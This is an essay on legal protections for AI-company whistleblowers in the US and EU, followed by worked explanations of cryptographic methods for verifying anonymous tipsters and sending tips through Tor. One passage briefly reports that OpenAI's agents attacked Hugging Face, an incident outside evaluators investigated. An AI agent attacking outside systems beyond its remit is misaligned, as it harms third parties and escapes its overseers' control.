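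In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. According to Wilson and colleagues, they alleged that OpenAI had imposed onerous non-disparagement terms, made staff give up the rewards Congress intended for whistleblowers, and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The last allegation is the most serious, because asking for consent reveals the whistleblower to the company. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

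Rule 21F-17 does not help with most AI dangers because it concerns securities law. Wilson and colleagues describe an argument for stretching the rule, which is that a company misleads its investors when it breaks its public safety commitments. They add that, by this logic, employees of a company that had made no commitments would have nothing to report, even if it was building something very dangerous.

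#### California and labour law

California limits gag clauses in several ways. Under SB 53, a developer cannot use a contract to stop the staff who manage catastrophic risks from making the reports that the law protects, or from reporting lawbreaking under Section 1102.5. LawAI had worried that a draft of the bill banned only policies that prevent whistleblowing and might not cover individual NDAs, but the enacted law names contracts as well.

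Another California law, in force since 2022, bars employers from using non-disparagement terms or similar agreements to prevent staff from disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". It grew out of concern about harassment but extends to any conduct the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. Unusually, it does not limit whom the employee may tell, so it could protect a conversation with a journalist. Employers may still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. It is unclear whether releasing a dangerous model would be an act "in the workplace".

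Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over pay or working conditions. An NDA therefore cannot stop engineers from telling each other, or a reporter, that they work 90-hour weeks. This protection usually does not cover complaints about public safety alone. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board ruled against nursing-home employees who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because they had acted out of concern for the residents rather than their own conditions. An engineer who fears for the public is in much the same position. The engineer has a stronger case if the complaint is also about working conditions, for example that managers make evaluators sign off on tests they had no time to run. In 2023 the Board held that merely offering a severance agreement with sweeping gag clauses breaks the law, but its view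 of such clauses tends to change with its membership.

#### The no-waiver clause in the AI bill

Under Section 3(c) of the U.S. Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the rights the bill creates "may not be waived or altered by any contract", policy or condition of employment, so an NDA could not remove them. Senator Grassley's office cites the chilling effect of NDAs on reports to the government as a reason for the bill, and says 22 groups wrote in support of it. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

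Bullock and Arnold think the clause clearly resolves the NDA problem. They are probably right about contracts, although the bill protects an employee only for a "lawful act" and a company might argue that breaking an NDA is unlawful. Accepting that argument would let the contract alter the employee's rights, which Section 3(c) forbids.

Trade-secret law is harder to get around because it is a statute, not a contract. The bill protects warnings about dangers that break no law, but the immunity in 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) requires a suspected violation. If an engineer revealed a trade secret while warning an agency about a legal but dangerous model, the company could argue that the disclosure was not a lawful act. Wilson and colleagues propose extending the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, which the bill as introduced does not do.

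### Who may receive a report

The table shows how far the law protects an engineer who discloses confidential information to each kind of recipient. The American column covers mainly federal and California law. The European column assumes the engineer is reporting a breach of EU law covered by the Whistleblower Directive.

| Recipient | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Rarely a breach of the NDA. California protects reports of lawbreaking and, from some staff, of catastrophic danger | The directive protects internal reports |
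| Regulator | California protects the same reports. Trade-secret immunity applies to suspected lawbreaking, and Rule 21F-17 to reports to the SEC | The directive protects the report, even if the engineer has not told the company first |
| Congress or a parliament | Federal law covers certain subjects, such as shareholder fraud at public companies and defence contracts. The AI bill would add AI dangers | Depends on national law |
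| Own lawyer | Legal advice is confidential. Trade-secret immunity applies to suspected lawbreaking | Legal advice is confidential under national rules |
| Nonprofit tip line | No general protection | No clear protection, unless the company has hired the nonprofit to run its internal channel |
| Outside safety evaluator | Generally only what the company has authorised | Much the same, though an evaluator working for the EU's AI Office might count as part of a regulator |
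| Journalist | Little, apart from working conditions and, in California, unlawful acts in the workplace | The directive protects the engineer if certain conditions apply |

Employees may be less free to disclose information to Congress than to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI had said it did not "prohibit" disclosures to law enforcement agencies, but that this statement did not appear to cover Congress. It was also unclear whether OpenAI would still punish employees for disclosures it did not prohibit.

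#### Going public in Europe

The directive overrides contracts more thoroughly than American law does. A worker who follows its rules does not break an NDA or trade-secret law, provided they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They cannot sign these rights away. The directive also protects a worker who tells the public, including through the press, if any one of the following is true:

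- The worker has reported to an authority, whether or not they told the company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within three months (six in some cases).
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- The worker has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would bring retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because somebody might destroy the evidence or because the authority might be colluding with the company.

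An engineer who learns on a Thursday that a model with a dangerous and unlawful flaw will be released on Monday could rely on the second condition, because three months would be too long to wait.

If nothing unlawful has happened, a European engineer has weaker arguments but still has some that an American lacks. The EU's trade-secrets directive exempts people who reveal "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, and misconduct need not be a crime. The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023). Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountants PwC in Luxembourg, had given a journalist documents about legal tax arrangements, and a court had fined him €1,000. The Court held that the fine violated his freedom of expression because the documents contributed to an important public debate. The ruling came 11 years after the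 2012 leak, so an engineer who relies on this precedent may have to wait a long time for an answer.

#### The outside evaluator

Safety staff may talk to outside evaluators as part of their job, which makes it easy to misjudge what they are allowed to say. In 2026 OpenAI let two outside groups, Redwood Research and METR, examine internal records of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR is a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. On 12 September Sam Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Koch et al. Less than three weeks later OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR in that investigation, along with Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

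The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the three fired researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him only verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and had not specified any message. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang's case instead concerned an executive's email, which she said she had opened by accident. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its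 policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator.

OpenAI has not published the messages, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the investigation had no precedent and that policies for it "were being developed in real time". This is plausible, and it puts employees in a bad position. An evaluator's permission to read some records does not authorise an engineer to describe others. Neither Section 1102.5, SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators among the people who may receive a protected report. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Until such rules exist, an engineer should get written permission before telling an evaluator anything new.

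### Three routes for one tip

Suppose an engineer in California has a test report showing that a model reliably helps users build conventional explosives. The company plans to release the model next month. The company has broken no law and made no false statement, and SB 53's list of catastrophic risks does not include conventional explosives. The engineer has signed an ordinary NDA and wants to tell someone outside the company.

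If the engineer sends the report directly to a nonprofit through a double-blind tip line, they breach the NDA as soon as the file arrives. The trade-secret immunity does not apply, because the nonprofit is neither an official nor an attorney and the engineer does not suspect a violation of law. The remaining defence is public policy, which is at its weakest here because no law forbids the release and the engineer did not go to the government.

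The company could then sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to help identify them. California courts require some evidence of a valid claim before they will unmask an anonymous speaker, and a leaked page from a confidential test report would supply much of that evidence. The company could also demand records from whoever checked the engineer's employment. Journalists have more protection. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California appeals court stopped Apple from using subpoenas to find out who had leaked a product plan to news websites. It is doubtful whether a tip line that publishes nothing would get the same protection.

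The nonprofit also takes a risk, because the company could accuse it of acquiring a trade secret that it knew the sender had a duty to protect. The Supreme Court has protected people who publish unlawfully obtained information on matters of public concern, but only if they had no part in obtaining it. A tip line that invites staff to upload confidential files is therefore in a weaker position than a newspaper that receives them unsolicited.

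The engineer can reduce these risks by sending less. Wilson and colleagues point out that a finding of substantial risk may not be a trade secret even if the method behind it is. The NDA probably covers both, but a vague warning does less damage and gives the company less to sue over. The engineer could also describe the problem in general terms and ask an expert how serious it sounds. Third Opinion, a service run by one of the groups behind the Wilson report, was designed to work this way.

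Going to a lawyer first is much safer. The engineer can describe the problem, show the contract and ask what it permits, and the lawyer must keep the conversation confidential. The trade-secret immunity does not strictly cover handing over the test report if nobody suspects a breach of law. But a company would rarely learn of the meeting, and a court would be reluctant to punish someone for seeking legal advice.

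The lawyer might also find a violation that the engineer missed. The company may have told a customer that the model refuses all questions about weapons, or promised in its published safety framework to run a test that it skipped. A reasonable suspicion of either could be enough for the trade-secret immunity and Section 1102.5 to apply. The lawyer can then approach a regulator without naming the engineer.

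This route becomes risky if the lawyer passes the file to a nonprofit or a reporter, because the immunity covers disclosure to an attorney but not what the attorney then does with the file. A tip line could reduce that risk by having lawyers receive the tips and hire technical experts to advise them. This would probably protect tipsters better than a line on which engineers read everything, but lawyers normally need to know who their clients are, which makes it harder for tipsters to stay anonymous.

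To report to a regulator, the engineer first has to find one that will act. The United States has no agency with a general duty to stop dangerous but legal AI releases. The engineer might try the state attorney general or a federal agency that deals with explosives. A confidential report to the government is easier to defend on public-policy grounds than a leak to a nonprofit, and a company would look bad suing over it. But the engineer still lacks the trade-secret immunity, and Section 1102.5 does not protect them from dismissal, because both depend on a suspected breach of law. The agency may also expose the engineer by accident. If it asks the company for "the explosives evaluation from March", the company can look up who had access to it.

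The federal bill would greatly improve this third route, because it covers dangers that break no law and its no-waiver clause would override the NDA. It would not help the nonprofit route. An engineer in the same position in Paris might already be able to use the regulator route, because the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to public safety. A release that would be legal in California could therefore break the law in Europe.

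### The case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons for wanting NDAs. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could steal a rival's model weights by hiring an employee who had access to them. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Theft of AI secrets already happens. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems.

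Some evidence is dangerous to release. Proof that a model helps people make a pathogen might include the questions that get past its safeguards and the answers it gave. If a newspaper or a hacked nonprofit leaked the file, the harm would be the same whether or not the whistleblower had been right to complain. This is a strong argument for restricting what staff may publish, but a much weaker one for restricting what they may tell a government office that can store the information securely.

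Wilson and colleagues think the fear that whistleblowers will expose trade secrets may be overblown. They found few cases where whistleblowers had harmed a company by revealing trade secrets, and in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. Their best example is Theranos, whose staff revealed that its blood-testing technology did not work. The small number of cases is only moderate evidence, since current law already deters such disclosures and few industries have a secret as valuable and as easy to copy as a model's weights. But a whistleblower hardly ever needs to reveal weights or training methods to show that a model is dangerous.

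As a compromise, LawAI proposes a secure official channel, such as a hotline or a government office experienced in handling sensitive AI information. If companies fear for their secrets, the law could protect only staff who report through that channel. Wilson and colleagues cite a precedent from industrial safety, where plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must share relevant trade secrets with accident investigators and compliance auditors but can require them to sign confidentiality agreements.

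An official channel also has drawbacks. An office holding reports about the weaknesses of every leading AI company would attract foreign spies. It would also be a poor place to report a project that the government had ordered, such as the drone in the earlier example. The federal bill would reduce this second problem by letting staff go to Congress as well. If both the office and Congress ignored a warning, the bill would not protect an engineer who then went to the press, but the EU directive might.

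A nonprofit tip line could work alongside an official channel. The trade-secret immunity covers disclosures that reach an official "directly or indirectly", which suggests that an intermediary may deliver them. A nonprofit could confirm that the sender is an insider and then forward an encrypted tip that only the official can open. No court appears to have ruled on this arrangement, but it would be much easier to defend as a disclosure "in confidence" than if the nonprofit read the tip.

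## Proving that an anonymous tipster works at the company

Before a nonprofit forwards a sealed tip to an official, it has to confirm that the sender works at the company. The easiest way is to look at a staff badge, but cryptographers have developed methods that require less trust in whoever does the checking. The table starts with the method that requires the most trust.

| Method | What the tipster supplies | What the recipient gets | Who could name the tipster | Status in December 2026 |
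|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or journalist | Name and proof of employment | That person's word | The lawyer or journalist | Standard practice |
| Code sent to work email | Work address, then the code | A verified account | The operator, and perhaps the employer | Deployed |
| Blind signature | Proof of employment and a disguised token | A signed token | Nobody from the token, though the checker knows who asked for one | Deployed in other products |
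| Ring signature | A secret key and colleagues' public keys | Proof that one of the group signed | Nobody from the signature | Deployed in cryptocurrency |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A signed email or login token, which stays on the tipster's device | Proof of an account at the company | Nobody from the proof, though the employer or login provider may have records | Working software, but whistleblowing versions are prototypes |

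### A lawyer or journalist who knows the name

A human checker can look at a payslip, hold a video call and ask questions that only an insider could answer. This works for people who are hard to verify with software, such as a contractor whose badge carries another firm's name. The recipient of the tip learns only that the checker believes the source is real.

Psst, the nonprofit that matches technology workers with similar concerns, relies heavily on lawyers. It received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away, but the vast majority of new clients wanted to remain anonymous, presumably to their employers and the public rather than to their own lawyers.

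In February 2026 Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, and that they verified signatures but let signers stay anonymous. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatures, about half of them anonymous. Readers of the Right to Warn letter had no such verification for its six anonymous signatories. The 2026 letter is good evidence that many AI staff will let strangers verify them, although signing a letter is much less risky than sending out a test result.

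This method fails to protect the tipster if the checker reveals who they are, a hacker steals the checker's notes, or a court orders the checker to identify them. It also depends on the checker's reputation, since a regulator has little reason to accept the word of a lawyer it has never heard of.

### A code sent to a work address

A tip line could check that a tipster works at the company by sending a code to their work email address and asking them to type it in, as many websites do to confirm an address. The operator would learn the address, and usually the name in it, but could promise to delete the address.

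Blind, an employee forum app unrelated to blind signatures, works this way. WorkLife (2022) reports that a new user receives a code at their work email address, and Blind then disconnects the address from the account. A user who loses their password therefore has to sign up again. Blind says that its patented system prevents even its own engineers from tracing users. Harvard D3's *Blind* calls it uncertain how well the app does this. That doubt is reasonable, because in 2018 Blind left a database exposed online that included some users' work email addresses.

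Blind told Going Concern, an accounting news site, that it opened a forum for a new workplace only once 100 to 200 employees had signed up, to make it harder for the company to identify individual users.

The larger problem is that the employer runs the mailbox. It can read the message with the code, or search its mail logs for everyone who received one. A code from a general forum like Blind is only mildly suspicious, but one from a whistleblowing service is much more so. The employer can also stop the code from arriving. Tesla staff complained that the company was trying to block Blind, according to Business Insider's *Tesla employees are complaining that the company is trying to block Blind*.

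The Applied Social Media Lab built prototypes for Psst that avoid sending anything suspicious to a work address:

- **Network check.** The employee visits Psst's server from the office, and the server recognises the company's block of internet addresses. The visit looks like traffic to an ordinary website, through a technique called domain fronting. Psst then signs a token stating that an anonymous user was recently inside the company's network.
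- **LinkedIn check.** LinkedIn and GitHub already verify work addresses. A browser extension proves that the user's LinkedIn page shows a verified address at the company, and hides the name.
- **Grocery list.** The tool invents a random shopping list, and the employee emails it from work to a personal account. The company's mail server automatically signs outgoing mail, so the employee can upload the message as proof.

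Each method has a weakness. Visitors can use an office network, and small companies often have no recognisable block of IP addresses. Google and Amazon stopped allowing domain fronting on their networks in 2018, which leaves fewer places to hide the traffic. The LinkedIn check depends on LinkedIn having verified the person's employment correctly. In the grocery-list prototype, the server that checks the message receives the whole email, including the sender's address. The employer may also keep a copy of the list, and could find the sender if it obtained the tool's records.

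### Blind signatures

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. David Chaum proposed blind signatures, which let someone sign a message without seeing it, in the early 1980s for untraceable electronic money. They are usually compared to signing a ballot inside an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official checks the voter's name on the outside and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the ballot, which the official never sees.

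For a tip line, the employee proves their identity to a checker and hands over a disguised token. The checker signs it. The employee then removes the disguise and has a valid signature on a token that the checker has never seen. Later the employee sends the signed token with the tip, over a connection that does not identify them.

RSA is a widely used signature system. A small example uses RSA with arithmetic modulo 33, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. The checker's public exponent is 3 and the secret exponent is 7.

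1. The employee picks the token 19 and a random disguising number, 2, and sends 19 × 2³ = 152, which leaves 20.
2. The checker computes 20⁷, which leaves 26, and returns it.
3. The employee divides by 2 and gets 13, the signature on 19.
4. Anyone can check it with the public exponent: 13³ = 2,197, which leaves 19.

The checker saw 20 and 26, and the tip's recipient sees 19 and 13. Another employee's token could also have produced 20 with a different disguising number, so the checker's records do not show whose token arrived with the tip.

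The mathematics of blind signatures is mature, and Apple has used them since 2022 to let iPhones assure websites that a visitor is probably not a bot. A badly designed tip line could still expose its tipsters. The checker could secretly use a different key for each employee and so recognise the tokens later, which employees can guard against by insisting on one published key. The cryptography also gives little protection if only one person asks for a token in the week before a tip arrives.

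The checker also ends up with a list of everyone who requested a token, which a court could demand. The best remedy is probably to give people an ordinary reason to be on the list, so that being on it doesn't suggest they had something to report. For example, a professional association could issue tokens to all its members each January.

Another remedy is to use a checker who never learns the tipster's name. Wang, Asharov and Pass, in *Blind Certificate Authorities*, describe one that certifies that someone controls an email address without learning the address. The checker relays the encrypted connection between the employee and the company's mail server, and inserts a secret number into an email the employee is sending to themselves. If the employee can report the number, the company's server must have accepted the email.

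*YouChoose*, by Varshney, Agrawal and Jhanwar, offers a simpler version. In its basic form, the employee sends two emails through the relay, which forwards one at random. The employee then has to say which one arrived. An outsider would guess correctly half the time, but would pass 20 tests in a row only about once in a million attempts. The prototype reaches a negligible error rate with a single email and adds about one second, compared with roughly three for the earlier method.

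Varshney and colleagues assume the mail server will not recognise the relay's internet address. An AI company with a good security team might well notice an employee logging in from an unfamiliar server, and many companies accept logins only from laptops the company owns.

### Ring signatures

A ring signature lets a tipster prove that someone in a group signed a tip, without anyone having to check who the tipster is. The tipster needs only their own secret key and their colleagues' public keys. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) illustrates the idea with a cabinet minister who wants to leak a story about the prime minister. An ordinary signature would name the source, and an unsigned message could have come from anyone. A ring signature that lists the whole cabinet convinces the journalist that a minister wrote the message. If there are *r* ministers, the journalist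 has no better than a 1 in *r* chance of identifying the author from the signature. The journalist could publish the signature for readers to check, and would have no name to give a judge.

The colleagues in the ring do not have to agree to be included, or even know that they are. This distinguishes ring signatures from the older group signatures, in which a manager sets up the group and can later reveal who signed. In a company, that manager might report to the people accused in the tip.

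#### A worked example

Rivest and colleagues built their scheme from RSA keys. A version based on Schnorr signatures, a common type of digital signature, is easier to follow by hand. This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents are calculated modulo 11. Each employee chooses a secret key *x* and publishes *y* = 2ˣ mod 23.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
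|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key *x* | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Public key *y* | 8 | 9 | 13 |

The scheme also needs a hash, a function that turns any input into a short number. The toy hash here is *c* = (4 + *R*) mod 11. The 4 stands for the text of the tip, and *R* is a number that changes at each step. Each person in the ring gets a challenge *c* and needs an answer *s*, and the two are linked by *R* = 2ˢ × *y*ᶜ. Person 2 signs the tip:

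1. Person 2 picks a random number, *k* = 4, and computes *R* = 2⁴ = 16. The hash gives 4 + 16 = 20, which leaves 9. This is person 3's challenge.
2. Person 2 does not know person 3's secret key, so they make up the answer *s* = 2. Then *R* = 2² × 13⁹, which leaves 12. The hash gives 16, which leaves 5. This is person 1's challenge.
3. Person 2 makes up the answer *s* = 6 for person 1. Then *R* = 2⁶ × 8⁵, which again leaves 12, and the hash again gives 5. This is person 2's own challenge.
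4. Person 2 cannot make up this last answer, because it has to lead back to the 16 from the first step. They calculate it with their secret key: *s* = *k* − *cx* = 4 − 5 × 5 = −21, which is 1 modulo 11.

The signature consists of person 1's challenge, 5, and the three answers (6, 1, 2). The recipient starts with the 5 and goes round the ring using only public keys:

| | Challenge *c* | Answer *s* | *R* | Next challenge |
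|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 | 9 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 2 | 12 | 5 |

The last challenge equals the first, so the signature is valid. If someone altered the tip so that the 4 became a 5, the last challenge would be 9 and the check would fail.

Nothing in the signature identifies person 2 as the signer. Person 1 could have produced exactly the same numbers by starting from *k* = 10, and so could person 3. More computing power would not help an investigator, because the signature fits all three equally well.

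The toy hash is insecure because it has only 11 possible outputs. An outsider who made up all three answers would close the ring about once in 11 tries. The keys are also small enough to find by trial and error. Real systems use hashes and keys of about 77 digits.

#### The list of staff keys

Ring signatures require a list of the public keys of the company's staff, and companies don't normally publish one. Varshney and colleagues conclude that the method needs the employer's cooperation. This is mostly right, but many AI engineers have a partial substitute because GitHub, where programmers share code, publishes the public keys its users register for logging in. A tipster could build a ring from colleagues' accounts, provided the signing software accepts those types of key. The ring would leave out managers, lawyers and anyone else who doesn't write code, and would include former employees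 who hadn't updated their profiles.

The list has to be public and the same for everyone. Suppose the tip line sends each visitor a private list of 500 keys, of which it invented 499. The visitor's signature would look anonymous, but only one real person could have made it. Staff can check that a public list contains people they know. Tipsters should also sign with the whole list. If one person signs two tips and includes different colleagues each time, anyone who learns that the tips share an author can rule out everyone who was included only once.

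A ring signature gets longer with each name on the list, so one covering thousands of staff would be very long. Newer systems shorten the proof by arranging the list as a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes entries together in pairs until a single number represents the whole list. *zk-X509* (2026) uses such a tree to hide which authority issued a person's identity certificate, and needs four hashes for 16 authorities. A list of 4,096 staff keys would need 12.

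### Zero-knowledge proofs over an email or a login

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The tipster can use one to prove that they hold a document signed by the company without revealing it. Companies already sign their email, so this doesn't require a list of staff keys.

Mail providers introduced the signing standard, DKIM, to fight spam. When an email leaves the company, its server signs the main header lines and a hash of the text. Anyone can check the signature against a key that the company publishes in the domain-name system (DNS). ZK Email, an open-source project, uses this signature to create an anonymous proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Generalized Regular Expression Matching for Anonymized Email Verification* (Londhe, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full email and its signature stay private. The recipient sees the mail server's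 public key, a pattern such as "the sender's address ends in this domain", and whatever part of the email the pattern reveals.

Londhe and colleagues prove that if two people's emails reveal the same text, nobody can tell from the proof which person's email was used to make it. Making a proof took as little as 3.8 seconds on a recent MacBook and checking one took about a fifth of a second, which is fast enough for ordinary use.

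Having a signed email from a company doesn't prove that someone works there, since a rejected job applicant has one too. The Applied Social Media Lab's grocery list addresses this by requiring the tipster to send particular words from inside the company. The prototype's main flaw is that the server sees the tipster's address, which combining the list with ZK Email would fix.

#### Signing in with Google

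StealthNote, an anonymous message board for members of an organisation, uses a login token in place of an email. Lisa A. (2025), in *StealthNote*, explains the process:

1. The user signs in with their Google work account, and the app adds a hash of their message to the request.
2. Google returns a token with the user's name, email address, company domain and the hash, all under Google's signature.
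3. The user's browser produces a proof that Google signed a token with this domain and this hash. The name, the address and the token itself never leave the device.
4. StealthNote's server checks the proof and Google's public key, then publishes the message. Other users can check the proof for themselves.

Without the hash, anyone could copy a valid proof and attach it to their own message. Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a whistleblowing prototype that applies the same principle by including a hash of the report in the token.

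The hash also creates a weakness, because Google sees it next to the user's name. If Google keeps a record and the report later becomes public, anyone with access to that record could hash the report and find out who signed in. A safer design would mix a random number into the hash and keep the result inside the proof. A second problem is that companies that use Google's work accounts can often see which outside apps their staff have signed in to, and can block those apps. Better mathematics cannot fix this, because an employer could suspect someone from a single login to a whistleblowing app without breaking the proof.

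Both kinds of proof depend on someone else's signature. A hacker who takes over the company's mail server or its DNS entry can create any number of fake employees. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) points out that a large quantum computer could forge the signatures on login tokens, which would also let outsiders pose as staff. It should not expose people who had already sent tips, because a perfect zero-knowledge proof contains no information about the hidden email.

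#### What the audits found

Mistakes in the code are a more immediate danger than quantum computers. ZK Email's *Audits* lists five commissioned audits between 2023 and October 2024 and links to fixes for most of them. In May 2024 zkSecurity found high- and medium-severity problems, which the project fixed. zkSecurity still recommended substantial changes to the part that matches text patterns, followed by another audit of that part. That August, Zellic's *ZK Email Comprehensive Security Assessment* (2024) found a way to bypass verification in the project's tool for controlling accounts by email. It also found that the code had not incorporated the fixes from the earlier pattern-matching audit.

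The most worrying findings concern a version written in Noir, the programming language that StealthNote also uses. Three reviewers spent three weeks on it for Consensys Diligence's *ZK Email Noir* (2024) and found a critical flaw in how the code handled a "from" line that ran over two lines of text. The flaw let a user produce a proof that a properly signed email came from an address that had not sent it. Another flaw allowed false claims about the subject line. The reviewers thought more problems probably remained.

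Login tokens are simpler than emails, and the one audit of comparable code went better. OpenZeppelin's *SSO Account Recovery Circuits Audit* (2025) found nine issues, none of critical or high severity, and the developers resolved them all. But that code was for recovering access to cryptocurrency accounts, and neither it nor the ZK Email code was a complete tip line. Both audits also predate the 2026 paper, which describes a new way of matching patterns. A tip line that adopts any of this software should pay for its own audit, and until then should treat a valid proof as strong but not conclusive evidence of employment.

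### Stopping one person from posing as several

Anonymity makes it easy for one employee to pose as ten. The original ring signatures make this worse, because nobody can tell whether two signatures came from the same person. This would be a serious flaw for a tip line that waits for a second tip before acting.

The usual solution is a one-time tag, or nullifier, which the software computes from the tipster's secret key and a number that the tip line assigns to a particular company or subject. The same person always gets the same tag for that subject, so the line can recognise repeat tips without learning who sent them. Ring signatures with such tags are called linkable, and cryptocurrencies such as Monero have used them to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

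Suppose the tip line in the worked example assigns the number 12 to reports about this company. Person 2's tag is 12⁵, which leaves 18 modulo 23. Persons 1 and 3 would get 3 and 16. The signature must also prove that the tag and one of the public keys come from the same secret key, or the tipster could invent a new tag each time. If the tip line assigns the number 4 to another subject, person 2's tag there is 12, and in a full-sized system nobody could link it to the 18. *PLATRS* (2026), a ring signature meant to resist quantum computers, also makes its tags depend on the event.

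Tags weaken anonymity slightly. Even someone with unlimited computing power can't identify the signer of a message without a tag, but if there is a tag, anyone who can work out secret keys from public keys can compute everyone's tag and look for a match. The tip line also has to choose its numbers so that nobody knows which power of 2 they are. In the toy example, 12 is 2¹⁰, so anyone could raise each public key to the tenth power and get the tags 3, 18 and 16 without knowing any secret keys.

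Emails and logins are harder to tag well. Consensys Diligence says ZK Email's developers suggested using a hash of the email's DKIM signature as the tag. This identifies the email, not the person, so an employee with 200 old emails could pose as 200 people. The employer could also hash the signatures in its own mail archive to find the matching email. Hashing the employee's address would give one tag per person, but the employer could find the match by hashing every address in its staff directory. A safer tag would include a secret number that a third party holds and uses without seeing the address. The tipster would then have to trust that party not to help the employer.

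Blind signatures, the older method, handle duplicates more simply. The checker gives each employee one token per year, and the tip line rejects reused tokens. This is a strong reason to use blind signatures if staff can find a checker they trust.

Some designers also want to expose people who abuse the system. Yu, Jie and Li (2025), in *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption*, propose a reporting system that can trace "malicious" whistleblowers. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) describes traceable ring signatures, which can reveal a signer who, for example, spends the same money twice. Malice, unlike double spending, is a matter of opinion, and an accused company will often see it in an honest tip. A tip line that exposed anyone who signed twice could also unmask an employee who was only correcting a mistake. The line only needs to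 show that both messages came from the same person, without revealing the name.

### Former staff, contractors and stolen accounts

Former staff are among the most useful whistleblowers, but they usually lose their work email on the day they leave. The LinkedIn check still works for those who verified their address before leaving. An old signed email also works if the former employee kept one and the tip line has a reliable record of the key the company was using at the time. The email proves only that the person once had an account, so the tip line should not describe them as a current employee.

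A date would help the recipient, but many DKIM signatures include the exact second at which the server signed the email, and an employer could look that up in its logs to identify the tipster. The tipster could instead reveal only the first four of the timestamp's ten digits, which places the email within a period of about 12 days.

A proof based on a company email or login shows only that the tipster controls an account, which could belong to an intern or a shared helpdesk. Some contractors have an address at the company's domain and will pass as employees. Others, such as outside testers who work through an agency, may know just as much but have no address. The tip line's operators could ask for proof of something more specific, such as membership in the safety team, but this might shrink the anonymity set from thousands of people to a dozen.

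A thief with an employee's password will pass any check based on email or logins. An employee can also lend their account or secret key to a journalist or a competitor, and cryptography can't prevent this. One-time tags limit the damage, because a stolen or borrowed account still counts as only one person.

Tags do not help if the employer is dishonest. It controls its own email domain and can create 50 new accounts in an afternoon, each with a valid signature and its own tag. It could use them to flood the line with false tips, or to send one that invites a real whistleblower to respond. Accepting only accounts that existed before a certain date would make this harder. Having a lawyer speak to the tipster before the line acts on a serious tip would also make it harder, but a tipster who agreed would give up some of the anonymity that the cryptography provided.

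## Sending a tip without being identified

A tipster who can prove that they work at the company can still be identified if the employer watches them send the tip. The tip passes through a device, a network and a server before anyone reads it, and whoever controls any of these can learn something about the sender.

The device matters most, because encryption cannot protect text from software that records the screen. Employers can install such software on work laptops and phones and log which files someone copies. When GIJN tried Psst's digital safe, the service kept reminding users to stay off work devices. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal documents in 2021, photographed them instead of copying the files. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that technology companies had responded to her leak by restricting access to information and watching their staff more closely.

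### Tor

On an ordinary connection, the internet provider can see which site a person visits, and the site can see the person's address. Tor, a free network run mostly by volunteers, hides the site from the provider and the address from the site. It uses a method called onion routing, in which the user's browser picks three relays and wraps the message in three layers of encryption, one for each relay. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals where to send the message next. The first relay has the addresses of the sender and the second relay, the second has only the addresses of the other two relays, and the third has the destination but not the sender's address.

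Tor does not hide that someone is using it. In December 2013 a Harvard student sent bomb threats through Tor to get out of an exam. According to the FBI's affidavit, the university found that he had used Tor on its wireless network in the hours before the threats, and he confessed when agents questioned him. A tipster who used Tor on an AI company's office network would run the same risk.

Someone who can watch both ends of a Tor connection may also match the timing and size of the traffic. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* accepts that an observer of all internet traffic might link a source to a particular server. An intelligence agency might be able to do this, but an AI company normally sees only its own network, so a tipster is much safer connecting from home than from the company's network.

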